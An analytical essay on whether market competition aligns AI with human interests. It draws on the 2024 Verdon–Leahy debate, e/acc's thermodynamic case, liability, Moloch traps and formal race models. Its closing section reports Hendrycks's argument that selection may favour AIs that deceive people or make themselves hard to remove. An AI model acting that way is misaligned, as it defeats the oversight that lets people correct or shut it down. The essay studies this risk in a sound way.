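# Do markets and techno-capital naturally align AI with human interests?

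## The claim, its background and the 2024 debate

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, holds that competition for customers keeps AI useful, reliable and safe, because customers stop paying for systems that aren't. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, holds that competition pushes developers to give up safety, and that markets serve human interests only within enforced limits. The two debated for nearly three hours in February 2024.

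"Aligned" has two meanings in this dispute. An AI is *aligned with the buyer* when it does what the person or firm paying for it wants. It is *aligned with people at large* when its effects serve human interests, including those of people who neither bought it nor use it. Leaded gasoline met the first standard very well but failed the second badly. From the 1920s, refiners added a lead compound to gasoline because it stopped engines from knocking, so drivers got what they paid for. But lead from the exhaust damaged the brains of children, who had not bought the gasoline.

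*Market selection* is the process in which firms keep and copy the products that buyers pay for and drop the rest. It responds to what buyers notice and care about, so it did little to remove the lead. The harm to the children was an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction and so is missing from the price. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is one way to put such a cost back into the price. Pleasing buyers also does not always help them. *Sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, may sell well.

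Leahy's side of the argument relies on a *multipolar trap*, often called "Moloch" in these debates, in which each competitor must give up something they all value or lose to those who do. A refiner who stopped adding lead while rivals kept selling the smoother-running fuel would probably have lost customers. When competitors give up a standard, such as careful safety testing, the trap is a *race to the bottom*.

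### Where "techno-capital" came from

Verdon's optimism about markets draws on the concept of *techno-capital*, which treats technology and capital as one self-reinforcing system in which profit funds technology and technology yields profit. The British philosopher Nick Land developed the idea in the 1990s, but his version was bleak for humans. He described capitalism as an intelligence that was assembling itself out of human labour and machinery, with no loyalty to the humans.

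E/acc adopted the picture but dropped the menace. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos". Forbes later revealed that the pseudonym was Verdon's, and he kept posting under it. E/acc supporters want to speed up technological and economic growth, and they oppose central control of AI. Their main adversaries are AI safety advocates and effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good one can, whose name e/acc parodies. The founders have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but object to letting fear direct it.

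Verdon described the movement's origins in a live audio talk on 4 February 2024, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024). He had been working on secret projects at Google X, felt isolated, and in 2021 began joining late-night conversations on Twitter with other people in technology. The pandemic had made people gloomy about the future, and Verdon and his friends decided to spread a culture of optimism. He advised young entrepreneurs to build whatever they thought would matter most, since the techno-capital machine would reward them with money to do it. He compared the economy to a brain, with companies as neurons and payments as the signals between them, so that useful connections grow stronger. A guest went further and said people are "merely neurons in a larger entity" that is smarter than they are. That idea resembles Land's views, though Land would not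 have offered it as a reason for optimism.

The phrase reached a much larger audience in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Andreessen credited "techno-capital machine" to Land and used it approvingly, to describe a system that creates abundance and works in people's favour. Land and Andreessen describe much the same mechanism but draw opposite conclusions about whom it benefits. Showing that a system organises itself and grows is therefore not enough to show that it serves the people inside it.

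### The debate

Verdon and Leahy met on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI research. The episode, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, came out on 3 February 2024 and billed Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer". Before Conjecture, Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a group known for releasing language models that anyone could download, so he already had experience with open technology. He asked most of the questions in the first two hours. Very few of them were directly about AI, and the chapter named after it starts an hour in and lasts about five minutes.

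Leahy began by asking whether governments should ban any technology at all, and this took a quarter of an hour. According to one viewer, who published running notes and leaned towards e/acc on practical questions, Verdon avoided answering for some time before accepting that a ban might sometimes be right. This small concession implies that market selection alone will not deal with every dangerous technology. The remaining dispute is over which technologies need more than that.

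The debaters spent the next eight minutes on leaded gasoline. It is a difficult example for people who trust buyers to sort good products from bad, because drivers had little reason of their own to stop buying it. Governments ended its sale for cars. The United States began its phase-out in the 1970s and banned the fuel for road cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A defender of markets can fairly reply that governments had already tolerated it for half a century. But lead did its damage slowly enough that even a late ban was worthwhile.

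Leahy then turned to a danger that could not be corrected after the fact. Some physicists think that the universe may sit in a "false vacuum", a state that looks stable but is not the lowest in energy. A device that tipped it into the lower state would destroy everything. Leahy asked what a civilisation should do if it learned how to build one, and whether it should hide the method. Verdon countered with a hypothetical about dangerous aliens, presumably because a civilisation that had held back its growth would be in a poor position to meet them. They then compared their tolerance for risk. The two thought experiments support opposite conclusions, and neither helps much with estimating how likely the danger is.

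#### Growth, value and the F-16

Leahy and Verdon then discussed growth and value for thirteen minutes. According to the viewer, Leahy argued that someone who cares only about growth must be ready to sacrifice everything else for it, and said that he also cared about things like puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why Leahy valued friendship, and suggested that evolution had built the feeling into humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was confusing "is" with "ought". Under this distinction, which goes back to David Hume, a fact about how a value arose does not establish whether anyone should hold it. Evolution may well explain why people like their friends, but it does not follow that they should value whatever evolution or the economy favours next.

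The viewer thought the reply unfair, and complained that one can make any goal look monstrous by pushing it to its limit. That complaint has some force against the debating tactic, but less as a defence of Verdon, because he presents growth as something that physics favours, and a law of physics has no exception for the things people love. When Verdon later said that e/acc was about maximising free energy (the energy available to do work), Leahy asked whether e/acc should therefore want the false vacuum to collapse. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's notes, Verdon admitted at least once in the debate that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values. If so, he needs some standard other than growth to tell good growth from bad.

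The conversation turned to AI, and Verdon then raised war and competition between countries. Leahy asked whether the blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet should be open source, free for anyone to copy and use. He pressed for an answer several times and then, the viewer reported, said he was only testing Verdon's intuitions. He followed up with his main question, which was whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source.

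Leahy later explained that he argued this way to find out whether Verdon would agree that an AI should stay closed if it were dangerous. Arguing about whether AI is dangerous is only worthwhile with someone who accepts that conditional, because someone who rejects it would not change position on learning that AI is dangerous. The method is sensible, but it depends on quick answers, which Leahy was not getting.

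Verdon favours openness for safety reasons. In AlphaGrowth's transcript, he warns that governments and large companies with a near-monopoly on AI could use it to steer what everyone else thinks, and that people will need their own AI to resist. He therefore wants to keep the gap in AI power between individuals and institutions within a reasonable range. The F-16 example tests this reasoning, because publishing the blueprints would do little for a private citizen, who has no factory, but would considerably help a hostile state that has one.

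The two then discussed offence and defence. Spreading a technology widely is fairly safe if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. A design for a lethal virus helps attackers far more, since making a virus can be cheap while treating each patient is expensive. Software patches may help defenders at least as much. Whether AI is more like the virus or the patch is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ by capability.

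#### Institutions and the bounds on competition

More than an hour and a half into the debate, the discussion turned to what Leahy would do. He said that AI was the most pressing case of a broader worry, and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons instead. He thought present institutions could not handle extremely powerful technology, though better ones might. The two then argued about institutions and regulation for 36 minutes, the longest stretch of the debate. Verdon agreed that improving institutions and working on policy were worthwhile, but thought it was far too early to act on AI. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would recognise it. According to the viewer, Verdon offered no test and said only that the time had not come. The viewer also thought it was too early, but had no test either.

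Their exchange on competition and regulation came closest to the question of whether markets align AI. Verdon defended the freedom to build things, or to go and live in the woods. Leahy compared libertarians to house cats, which depend completely on a household they neither understand nor appreciate. He argued for bounds on competition, which every working market already has. Firms could, in principle, compete by killing their rivals, but they mostly don't, because a state with a monopoly on violence would stop them. Competition is useful within that limit, and Leahy wants society to set similar limits on AI development, backed by law. He made the point with a thought experiment about killing that even sympathetic viewers found ill-judged.

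Like Leahy, Verdon thinks that markets rest on enforcement. In the talk on 4 February he described law as a kind of software that runs on force, and said a country needs "an orderly society, to some extent, to run a proper legal system". He added that a state with a complete monopoly on violence could become oppressive. Verdon worries more about who controls enforcement, while Leahy worries more about what happens where it doesn't reach.

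Near the end of the debate, Leahy argued that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will eventually roll one that destroys it. If the risk of destruction stays at 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is below one in 20,000. If the risk instead starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. The argument therefore shows that the risk has to fall, and fairly fast, but not how large it is now or how much of it comes from AI.

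The viewer objected that Leahy was attacking a position nobody held, since Verdon had not promised to accelerate for ever whatever happened. That seems right, but a willingness to slow down later only lowers the risk if someone can tell when to do it, and Verdon had left that question open.

### Reactions

Viewers disagreed about who had done better. The note-taker thought the two had spent most of the time talking past each other, and that Leahy's manner had embarrassed the AI safety movement. Another viewer replied that Leahy had been right throughout and Verdon had been evasive. Mowshowitz accused Verdon of repeatedly moving between modest claims and much stronger ones, often within a few minutes. Verdon complained that Leahy had been grandstanding.

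The talk on 4 February gives some support to the more modest version of Verdon's position. Discussing how central banks steer an economy by changing a single interest rate, he said "I'm not for total zero top down control", and that such control had to be "super light touch". He objected that AI safety advocates wanted "absolute control over AI", including the power to decide who may build it.

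## The case that markets select for AI that serves people

Verdon has two arguments for trusting markets with AI. The first is that buyers stop paying for AI that fails them. The second is that physics favours whatever captures more energy, and that markets are how civilisation does this. He often treats these as one argument, but they rest on different premises, and only the first depends on humans.

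### The argument from buyers

Guillaume Verdon gave the fullest version of this argument in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Companies run copies of an AI model on their servers and charge for access. Running the copies costs money, so they drop models that nobody pays for. Verdon said that if a model counts as alive while copies of it are running, then people already decide which AIs live, and they keep the useful ones.

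Liability can also lead markets to select for AI that serves people. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to read scans. If the system misses tumours and the hospital has to compensate the patients, the hospital has good reason to switch to a more reliable system, and developers have good reason to build one. This argument works only if the buyer pays for the system's faults. Verdon said that whoever deploys an AI "is liable for or should be liable for what it does". If deployers are already liable, the incentive exists now, but if they only should be, someone has to pass and enforce a law first. The argument then becomes a case for one fairly demanding kind of regulation.

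The buyer also has to be able to see the fault. Fridman read out four proposals from a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers: access for independent auditors, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory precautions when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the budget share arbitrary and said firms would spend whatever they needed to be reliable enough to compete. He expected auditing firms to appear without a mandate, because customers would want someone other than the seller to certify the product.

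Markets have produced independent safety testing before. Fire insurers in the United States backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, which tested electrical goods. The insurers had to pay when such goods burned a building down. But before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Auditors seem more trustworthy when the people paying them lose money from a missed fault, so the case for relying on markets to audit AI also depends on liability.

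Verdon's last step is to compare the market to the people who turned wolves into dogs. They kept the animals that suited them, and he expects the market to domesticate AI in the same way. One strength of the analogy is that breeders changed the temperament of wolves without knowing anything about genes. Buyers might likewise shape AI without understanding what goes on inside a neural network.

But markets select for AI that serves people only if humans keep doing the choosing. Dogs never took over the breeding, whereas AI systems can choose suppliers, write software and help to train their successors. When Fridman raised Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans, Verdon replied with a modest guess about the future. He said that humans working with AI are a powerful combination, and that it wasn't clear AI alone would outcompete it. In mid-2026 he added on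 Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that current models have little interest in their own survival. They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He accepted that this could change, and thought that people who then threatened to destroy the machines would help to bring about a war with them.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only the conclusion that markets select for AI that serves its buyers, which is weaker than the one Verdon wants. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon explained "aligned" as "they do what you want them to do", where "you" is the customer. Asked whether there was any case for caution, he said that the market would supply it, because people don't put capital into things with "negative utility to them". But leaded gasoline was useful to drivers even though it harmed other people. Fridman objected that buyers often lack information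 and that some sellers manipulate them, and Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech and freedom of information. Those freedoms help when a fault is hidden, but they help much less when the buyer knows about the harm and someone else suffers it. The argument can extend from buyers to people in general only if there is liability for harm to outsiders.

### The argument from physics

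Verdon and Bayeslord, the pseudonymous co-founder of e/acc, set out the physics in a 2022 blog post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with life, which takes in free energy as food or sunlight and gives off heat, leaving the energy more spread out and less useful. Entropy measures this spreading. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb it well, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

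The word "exponentially" comes from a sound result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. Take a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, and compare the chance that it follows some path with the chance that it follows the same path in reverse. In a simple form, the theorem gives

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat given off along the way and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is 10kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Processes that give off a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo. However, the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, and not with everything else that could have happened. A growing forest and a forest fire both give off heat, and the theorem doesn't say which to expect. England's proposal is a further hypothesis, which his group has supported in some simulated systems. Applying it to whole economies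 is a much bigger step.

The Notes argue that life copies itself because more copies use more free energy, and that evolution is a special case of the same principle. Intelligence lets an organism adapt within its lifetime, whereas evolution takes generations. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents, and they compete for resources. Verdon and Bayeslord argue that capitalism moves resources to the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation. They therefore regard it as a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land.

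Part of this case is convincing even without the argument from thermodynamics. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. But prices reflect the wishes of people with money to spend, and they leave out externalities.

The third part of the argument is that selection depends on variety. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proved that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how widely fitness differs among its members. Suppose that half of a market belongs to firms growing at 2% a year and half to firms growing at 10%. The average growth rate is 6%, and it begins to rise by about 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain market share. If every firm grew at 6%, the average would not change. Verdon infers that rules that make firms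 more alike slow progress.

The arithmetic is right as long as each firm's own growth rate stays fixed. But "fitness" here just means growth, so variety speeds up selection for whatever the market rewards, good or bad. If the faster firms grow at 10% because they skip safety tests and leave outsiders to suffer the accidents, the average rises just as quickly.

Leahy objected in the debate that an "is" doesn't give an "ought", and this objection applies to the whole argument. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to return its nutrients to the soil. Verdon could reply that the goal of e/acc is for life to grow, which is a reason to treat her. But a tumour also captures free energy, and it multiplies faster than the tissue around it. The goal of growth supports treating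 the woman only in the longer term, because the tumour dies with her.

Verdon has moved towards a longer-term view. On Manifold he said that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, and that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of how likely an organism is to persist. He would measure progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures and how long it lasts. This is a better goal than raw growth, but it could also justify caution, because a civilisation that wants to last should sometimes turn down a profitable risk.

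Thermodynamics doesn't determine how fast civilisation should grow, even if one accepts growth as the goal, since a candle and an explosion both obey the second law. *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (2013) models civilisation as a structure that grows when it has large energy reserves, can add new material using little energy, and decays slowly. If it dissipates energy as fast as it consumes it, its size stays the same. Dobruskin (2021), in *Thermodynamics approach to near future of civilization*, argues that energy use disturbs the planet's balance, so civilisation will peak and then have to settle at a lower level.

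*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Verdon's. It warns that computing could overload the biosphere, but rejects slowing down on the grounds that growing complexity is a physical imperative and that advanced AI could sharply cut the waste heat from the rest of civilisation. The second reason is an uncertain forecast about engineering.

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald drew a rule of thrift from the same science in 1912: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes this rule to argue for travelling to the stars and putting their wasted energy to intelligent use. If people can derive growth, decline and thrift from the same laws, their conclusions must come mostly from their values or their forecasts.

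### Whether growth needs humans

Verdon's two arguments differ on who does the choosing. In the first, buyers choose, and they matter because they are people with human wants. In the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by contrast, Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon is one of the self-described post-humanists, who expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms to spread through space.

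If AI-run companies that sold mainly to each other grew faster than companies that kept people involved, selection would no longer follow what people want. That would be a failure by the standard of the buyer argument but a success by the standard of the physics argument.

Verdon does not want AI to kill everyone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* pointed out that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter saw the belief that markets align AI as the main difference between e/acc and its critics. But valuing consciousness protects humans only if machines can't be conscious. The Notes suggest that machines can be, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be outcompeted. Verdon and Bayeslord offer no evidence for either claim.

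His main answer is that humans will merge with AI or live alongside it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said people will most likely augment themselves with AI, much as they already do with phones, while other AIs unlike anything biological will also exist. He thinks trade can keep the two sides aligned because it already does so for companies, which combine many people and machines and can do things no individual can.

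The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. People own companies, work for them, buy from them and can sue them, so a company that ignored people entirely would soon be in trouble. An AI-run economy might not depend on people in any of these ways. Trade can still benefit the less productive party, but it doesn't guarantee that party a living. Horses, for example, did useful work alongside people for thousands of years, but engines replaced them once they became cheaper than feeding horses.

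Verdon was blunter on Manifold, where he said that humans who stay as they are will gradually lose fitness and die out. Others may change their genes with AI's help or merge with machines through wearables and implants, and some machines will have no connection to humans at all. He expected all of these outcomes and said he was at peace with them. His position is coherent, but only people willing to change would have a future under it, which falls well short of AI serving people at large.

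### The case against central control

Verdon's strongest argument is probably his case against central control, which doesn't depend on the physics. His first concern is *regulatory capture*, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. A giant company could easily absorb a $10 million annual licence fee that would put a start-up out of business. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he warned of a "government backed AI cartel" and described AI power in very few hands as one of the biggest existential risks. He thought history made that danger far more credible than stories about rogue machines.

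He borrowed an idea from quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many parts so that damage to one part doesn't destroy it. A society with one centre of control over AI lacks that protection, because anyone who corrupts the centre controls all of the AI. His example was OpenAI, which had nearly fallen apart a few weeks earlier because of a decision by a handful of board members. He also argued that demands for safety never end, because a regulator who has 99.9999% safety can always ask for another nine. But in practice regulators do stop. Under American aviation rules, for example, a catastrophic system failure is acceptable if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours.

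Verdon's alternative, as in the debate, is open-source AI, with free models trailing the leading companies closely enough that no company can dominate the market. He has similar worries about hardware, where Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC makes the chips and ASML makes the machines TSMC relies on. His company, Extropic, is developing a different kind of AI chip, so he also has a financial stake in the argument. Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* describes the company's aim as getting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive quickly and outside the control of any single corporation or government. He has since called for a "Second Amendment" for computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms.

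Openness partly conflicts with the buyer argument, though. Free models let many more people look for faults, which helps buyers, but they also give powerful systems to people who could never pay for the damage they might cause. Verdon wants "every kid in their mom's basement" to have access, and liability does little to deter people with little money to lose.

The plan also depends on how AI improves. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. For example, if each AI's growth rate is proportional to the level it has reached and one starts 10% ahead, it will be 83% ahead by the time the follower has grown fivefold. Verdon told Fridman that he expected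 "one big exponential" and no runaway, so his balance of power depends on that forecast.

By mid-2026 Verdon thought that one laboratory, Anthropic, was trying to upset the balance. He said on Manifold that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was obsessed with building a "singleton", a single dominant AI, and that a lab focused on market demand wouldn't be building one. Customers generally prefer several suppliers, but investors are also part of the market, and they often prefer to own the only one. In the same interview Verdon said that the heads of AI labs had pursued human-level AI because they expected it to bring in a lot of revenue. Several rival labs could sell such a system without any becoming dominant, but by his account commercial motives still drive the race to build it.

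Verdon also said he used to want pure decentralisation. He still accepts light-touch central control, as he did in 2024, but thinks "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works.

### Other arguments for openness and competition

Some of Verdon's allies reach similar conclusions without relying on thermodynamics. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), Andreessen argued that AI has no goals of its own, and that companies will sell it cheaply to everyone because the largest market brings the most profit. The economist Robin Hanson doesn't expect AIs to keep human values, since each human generation has drifted from the values of the last. He puts more trust in law and property, which already let people with very different values live together. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues for openness on political grounds.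 He says people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, so a few companies shouldn't control them all.

Buterin shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power but trusts the market less. He proposes defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that protect people, and has argued that maximising profit won't automatically favour them. For example, a café that filters its air also protects everyone its customers would otherwise have infected, but those people don't pay the café, so it will tend to buy too little filtering. The programme for *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) lists defence against biological threats, computer security and decentralised AI among the movement's interests. In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a debate with Verdon on the a16z crypto show, Buterin said that AGI in eight years would be safer than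 AGI in four, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. On monopoly, Verdon replied that broad acceleration is the best remedy, according to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

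## The case that competition weakens safety

In a November 2024 Future of Life Institute interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy said that most bad outcomes come from the incentives people face. He does not think AI companies race because bad people run them. When a developer cares enough about the danger to stop, someone who cares less takes their place. The same thing happens inside companies. Leahy gives no weight to an AI executive who plays down the risk, just as he would ignore an oil executive who plays down climate change, because a person with the opposite view wouldn't have the job.

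He therefore doubts that a lab can fix the problem by behaving better on its own. He thinks its head should go to the government, the United Nations and the newspapers, admit to being stuck in a race, and ask them to stop everyone at once. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues make a similar case in *The Compendium*, an online introduction to AI risk for non-technical readers. They argue that the companies racing to AGI cut corners on safety and undermine regulation, and that humanity needs global governance to stop them. By August 2026 Leahy wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be illegal everywhere, according to Ashby's *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026).

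Some people at the labs have since come close to following his advice. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that petition signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone. By September, executives and researchers were asking governments and rivals for restraint across the field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, but the White House pushed back. These statements fit Leahy's description of the trap, but they are weak evidence of anyone's motives, since a leading lab also gains if the labs behind it have to slow down. In *The Depth-Psychology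 of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that the proposal was ever meant to work and attributes it partly to self-deception.

Markets are only part of Leahy's explanation. He told the Future of Life Institute that the race makes little sense in purely economic terms. On his account, people who believed that AGI would bring utopia started it, and large technology companies joined later because they wanted power. He said that if AGI were a long way off, he would prefer the large companies to be in charge, because they are more predictable and so easier to regulate. This concedes something to Verdon, since it treats an ordinary commercial motive as safer than a grand mission. But Leahy thinks AGI is close, and in that case the companies' money mostly speeds up the race.

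He also thinks that AI companies already do a lot of harm to other people. His examples include more convincing scams, artists' lost income and social media on which nobody can tell whether they are arguing with a person. He gave no measurements, and social media had many problems before chatbots. In an earlier interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he argued that a company whose share price depends on deploying AI widely will not want to switch it off.

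### A lake with a thousand fish farms

The name "Moloch" for such traps comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). It describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and stops a farm's waste completely. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

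Now suppose one farmer switches the filter off. That farmer saves $300, loses $1 to the dirtier water and earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, however many have already switched off, so if they all act in their own interest, they all end up earning nothing, even though they can see this coming. A voluntary pact doesn't help much, because each farmer earns the most by breaking it while the others keep it.

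An enforced rule does help, and it doesn't have to be a ban. Under a liability rule, polluters would have to pay their neighbours for the damage, so switching off the filter would save $300 and cost $1,000. Verdon also accepts liability in some form.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and suggests that making them 95% selfish would be enough for niceness to win. It wouldn't be enough on this lake, at least if "95% selfish" means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents. A farmer would then weigh the $999 of harm to others as about $50, far less than the $299 he gains by turning off his filter. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to leave it on.

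But people also watch and punish one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries and irrigation systems that local users had managed well for generations without a central authority. Those that lasted generally had monitoring and penalties, so Ostrom's work supports Leahy's view that enforcement is needed and Verdon's view that it can work without central control. There are only a few leading AI labs, so they should find it easier to watch one another. But a single lab that cheats could conceivably cause the whole disaster, whereas a farmer who cheats costs each neighbour only $1.

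The fish farmers are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Axios describes the AI labs the same way, but Leahy disagrees. He thinks that AGI built in a hurry would kill everyone, whoever built it. If a rival is already racing, joining in would only make that happen slightly sooner, so a lab gains nothing by defecting.

If every developer believed this, the race would stop without enforcement. It continues because many developers think they have a reasonable chance of controlling what they build, or at least a better chance than their rivals. A lab that puts its own chance at 30% and its rival's at 10% has a reason to race, even though it expects to fail. Leahy's case for enforced limits therefore relies both on developers' incentives and on their being wrong about the danger, or at least disagreeing about it.

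### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how much safety developers give up. In one version, two teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus s wins.

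The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to both teams, and a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser. The variable e, which Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by dropping to just under s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes if

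s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which is the same as s > Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the teams mind losing half as much, so that e = 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. At e = 0.2 the leader can afford complete safety.

The follower never overtakes the leader here, but the threat of being overtaken is enough to make the leader cut precautions. The leader has to cut more as its lead shrinks, and safety falls to zero if the teams are level.

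Adding teams raises the risk, because the top two are then usually closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, which would be 50% if neither of two teams knew its own capability or its rival's. This is a problem for anyone relying on buyers, because buyers need to know which AI is better, and developers can use the same information to see how close their rivals are.

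It is an even bigger problem for Verdon's plan to keep free models close behind the leading ones. A small gap protects people from a monopoly, but in this model it also leaves the leader little room for safety. Verdon could answer that AI has no finish line, and that a lab that comes second this year can sell a better product next year. *Against racing to AGI*, which is aimed mainly at governments, also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, losing would matter less, e would be lower, and everyone could be more cautious.

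A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms speeds up the industry and makes the result more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. These firms are a theoretical counterexample to Verdon's claim that people don't put capital into things with negative utility to them.

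### How much buyers can repay

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety only slows developers down. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety to make AI that works in the real world. Verdon's argument about buyers is similar. The example below extends the formula to account for this, but it is only an illustration and does not appear in the 2013 paper.

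Suppose that buyers repay a share b of what safety costs, by paying more for a safer product or choosing it more often. Each unit of safety then sets a team back by only 1 − b. To overtake, the follower has to cut safety by Δ/(1 − b) instead of Δ, and the leader can choose

s = Δ / (e(1 − b))

again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the risk of disaster when e = 1.

| Share of safety's cost that buyers repay | Leader ahead by 0.2 | Leader ahead by 0.05 |
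|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 80% | 95% |
| Half (b = 0.5) | 60% | 90% |
| Four-fifths (b = 0.8) | 0% | 75% |

Buyers can remove the danger entirely by repaying 80% of the cost of safety when the lead is 0.2, but they have to repay 95% when it is 0.05. Verdon wants both buyer pressure and close competition, but in this model close competition cancels most of the benefit of buyer pressure. The size of the lead stops mattering only if b reaches 1, meaning that buyers repay the full cost of safety.

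The dispute between Verdon and Leahy is largely about b, which counts only the safety that buyers can see and value. A bank will pay for a customer-service model that doesn't invent account balances, so b for that kind of reliability may be close to 1. The bank gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger design a virus. A model that a lab keeps for its own research has no outside buyers. A lab under competitive pressure would presumably cut the kinds of safety with the lowest b first, and its products could still look reliable. Liability raises b for preventing harm to outsiders, but only if the lab can afford the damages and someone survives to sue.

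### Selection, domestication and weeds

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extends the argument from developers to the AIs themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread. AI has all three, since developers try many versions, build on some and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to whichever AIs get results, including some that deceive people or make themselves hard to remove. He calls such AIs "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they have any feelings about themselves.

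The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI evolves in a loose sense, but argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Wild animals had to survive rivals and predators, which rewarded aggression and self-preservation. People with foresight can instead select docile and obedient variants, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. They think this can work even in a ruthless market. Their argument is a more careful version of Verdon's comparison with dogs, and a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines.

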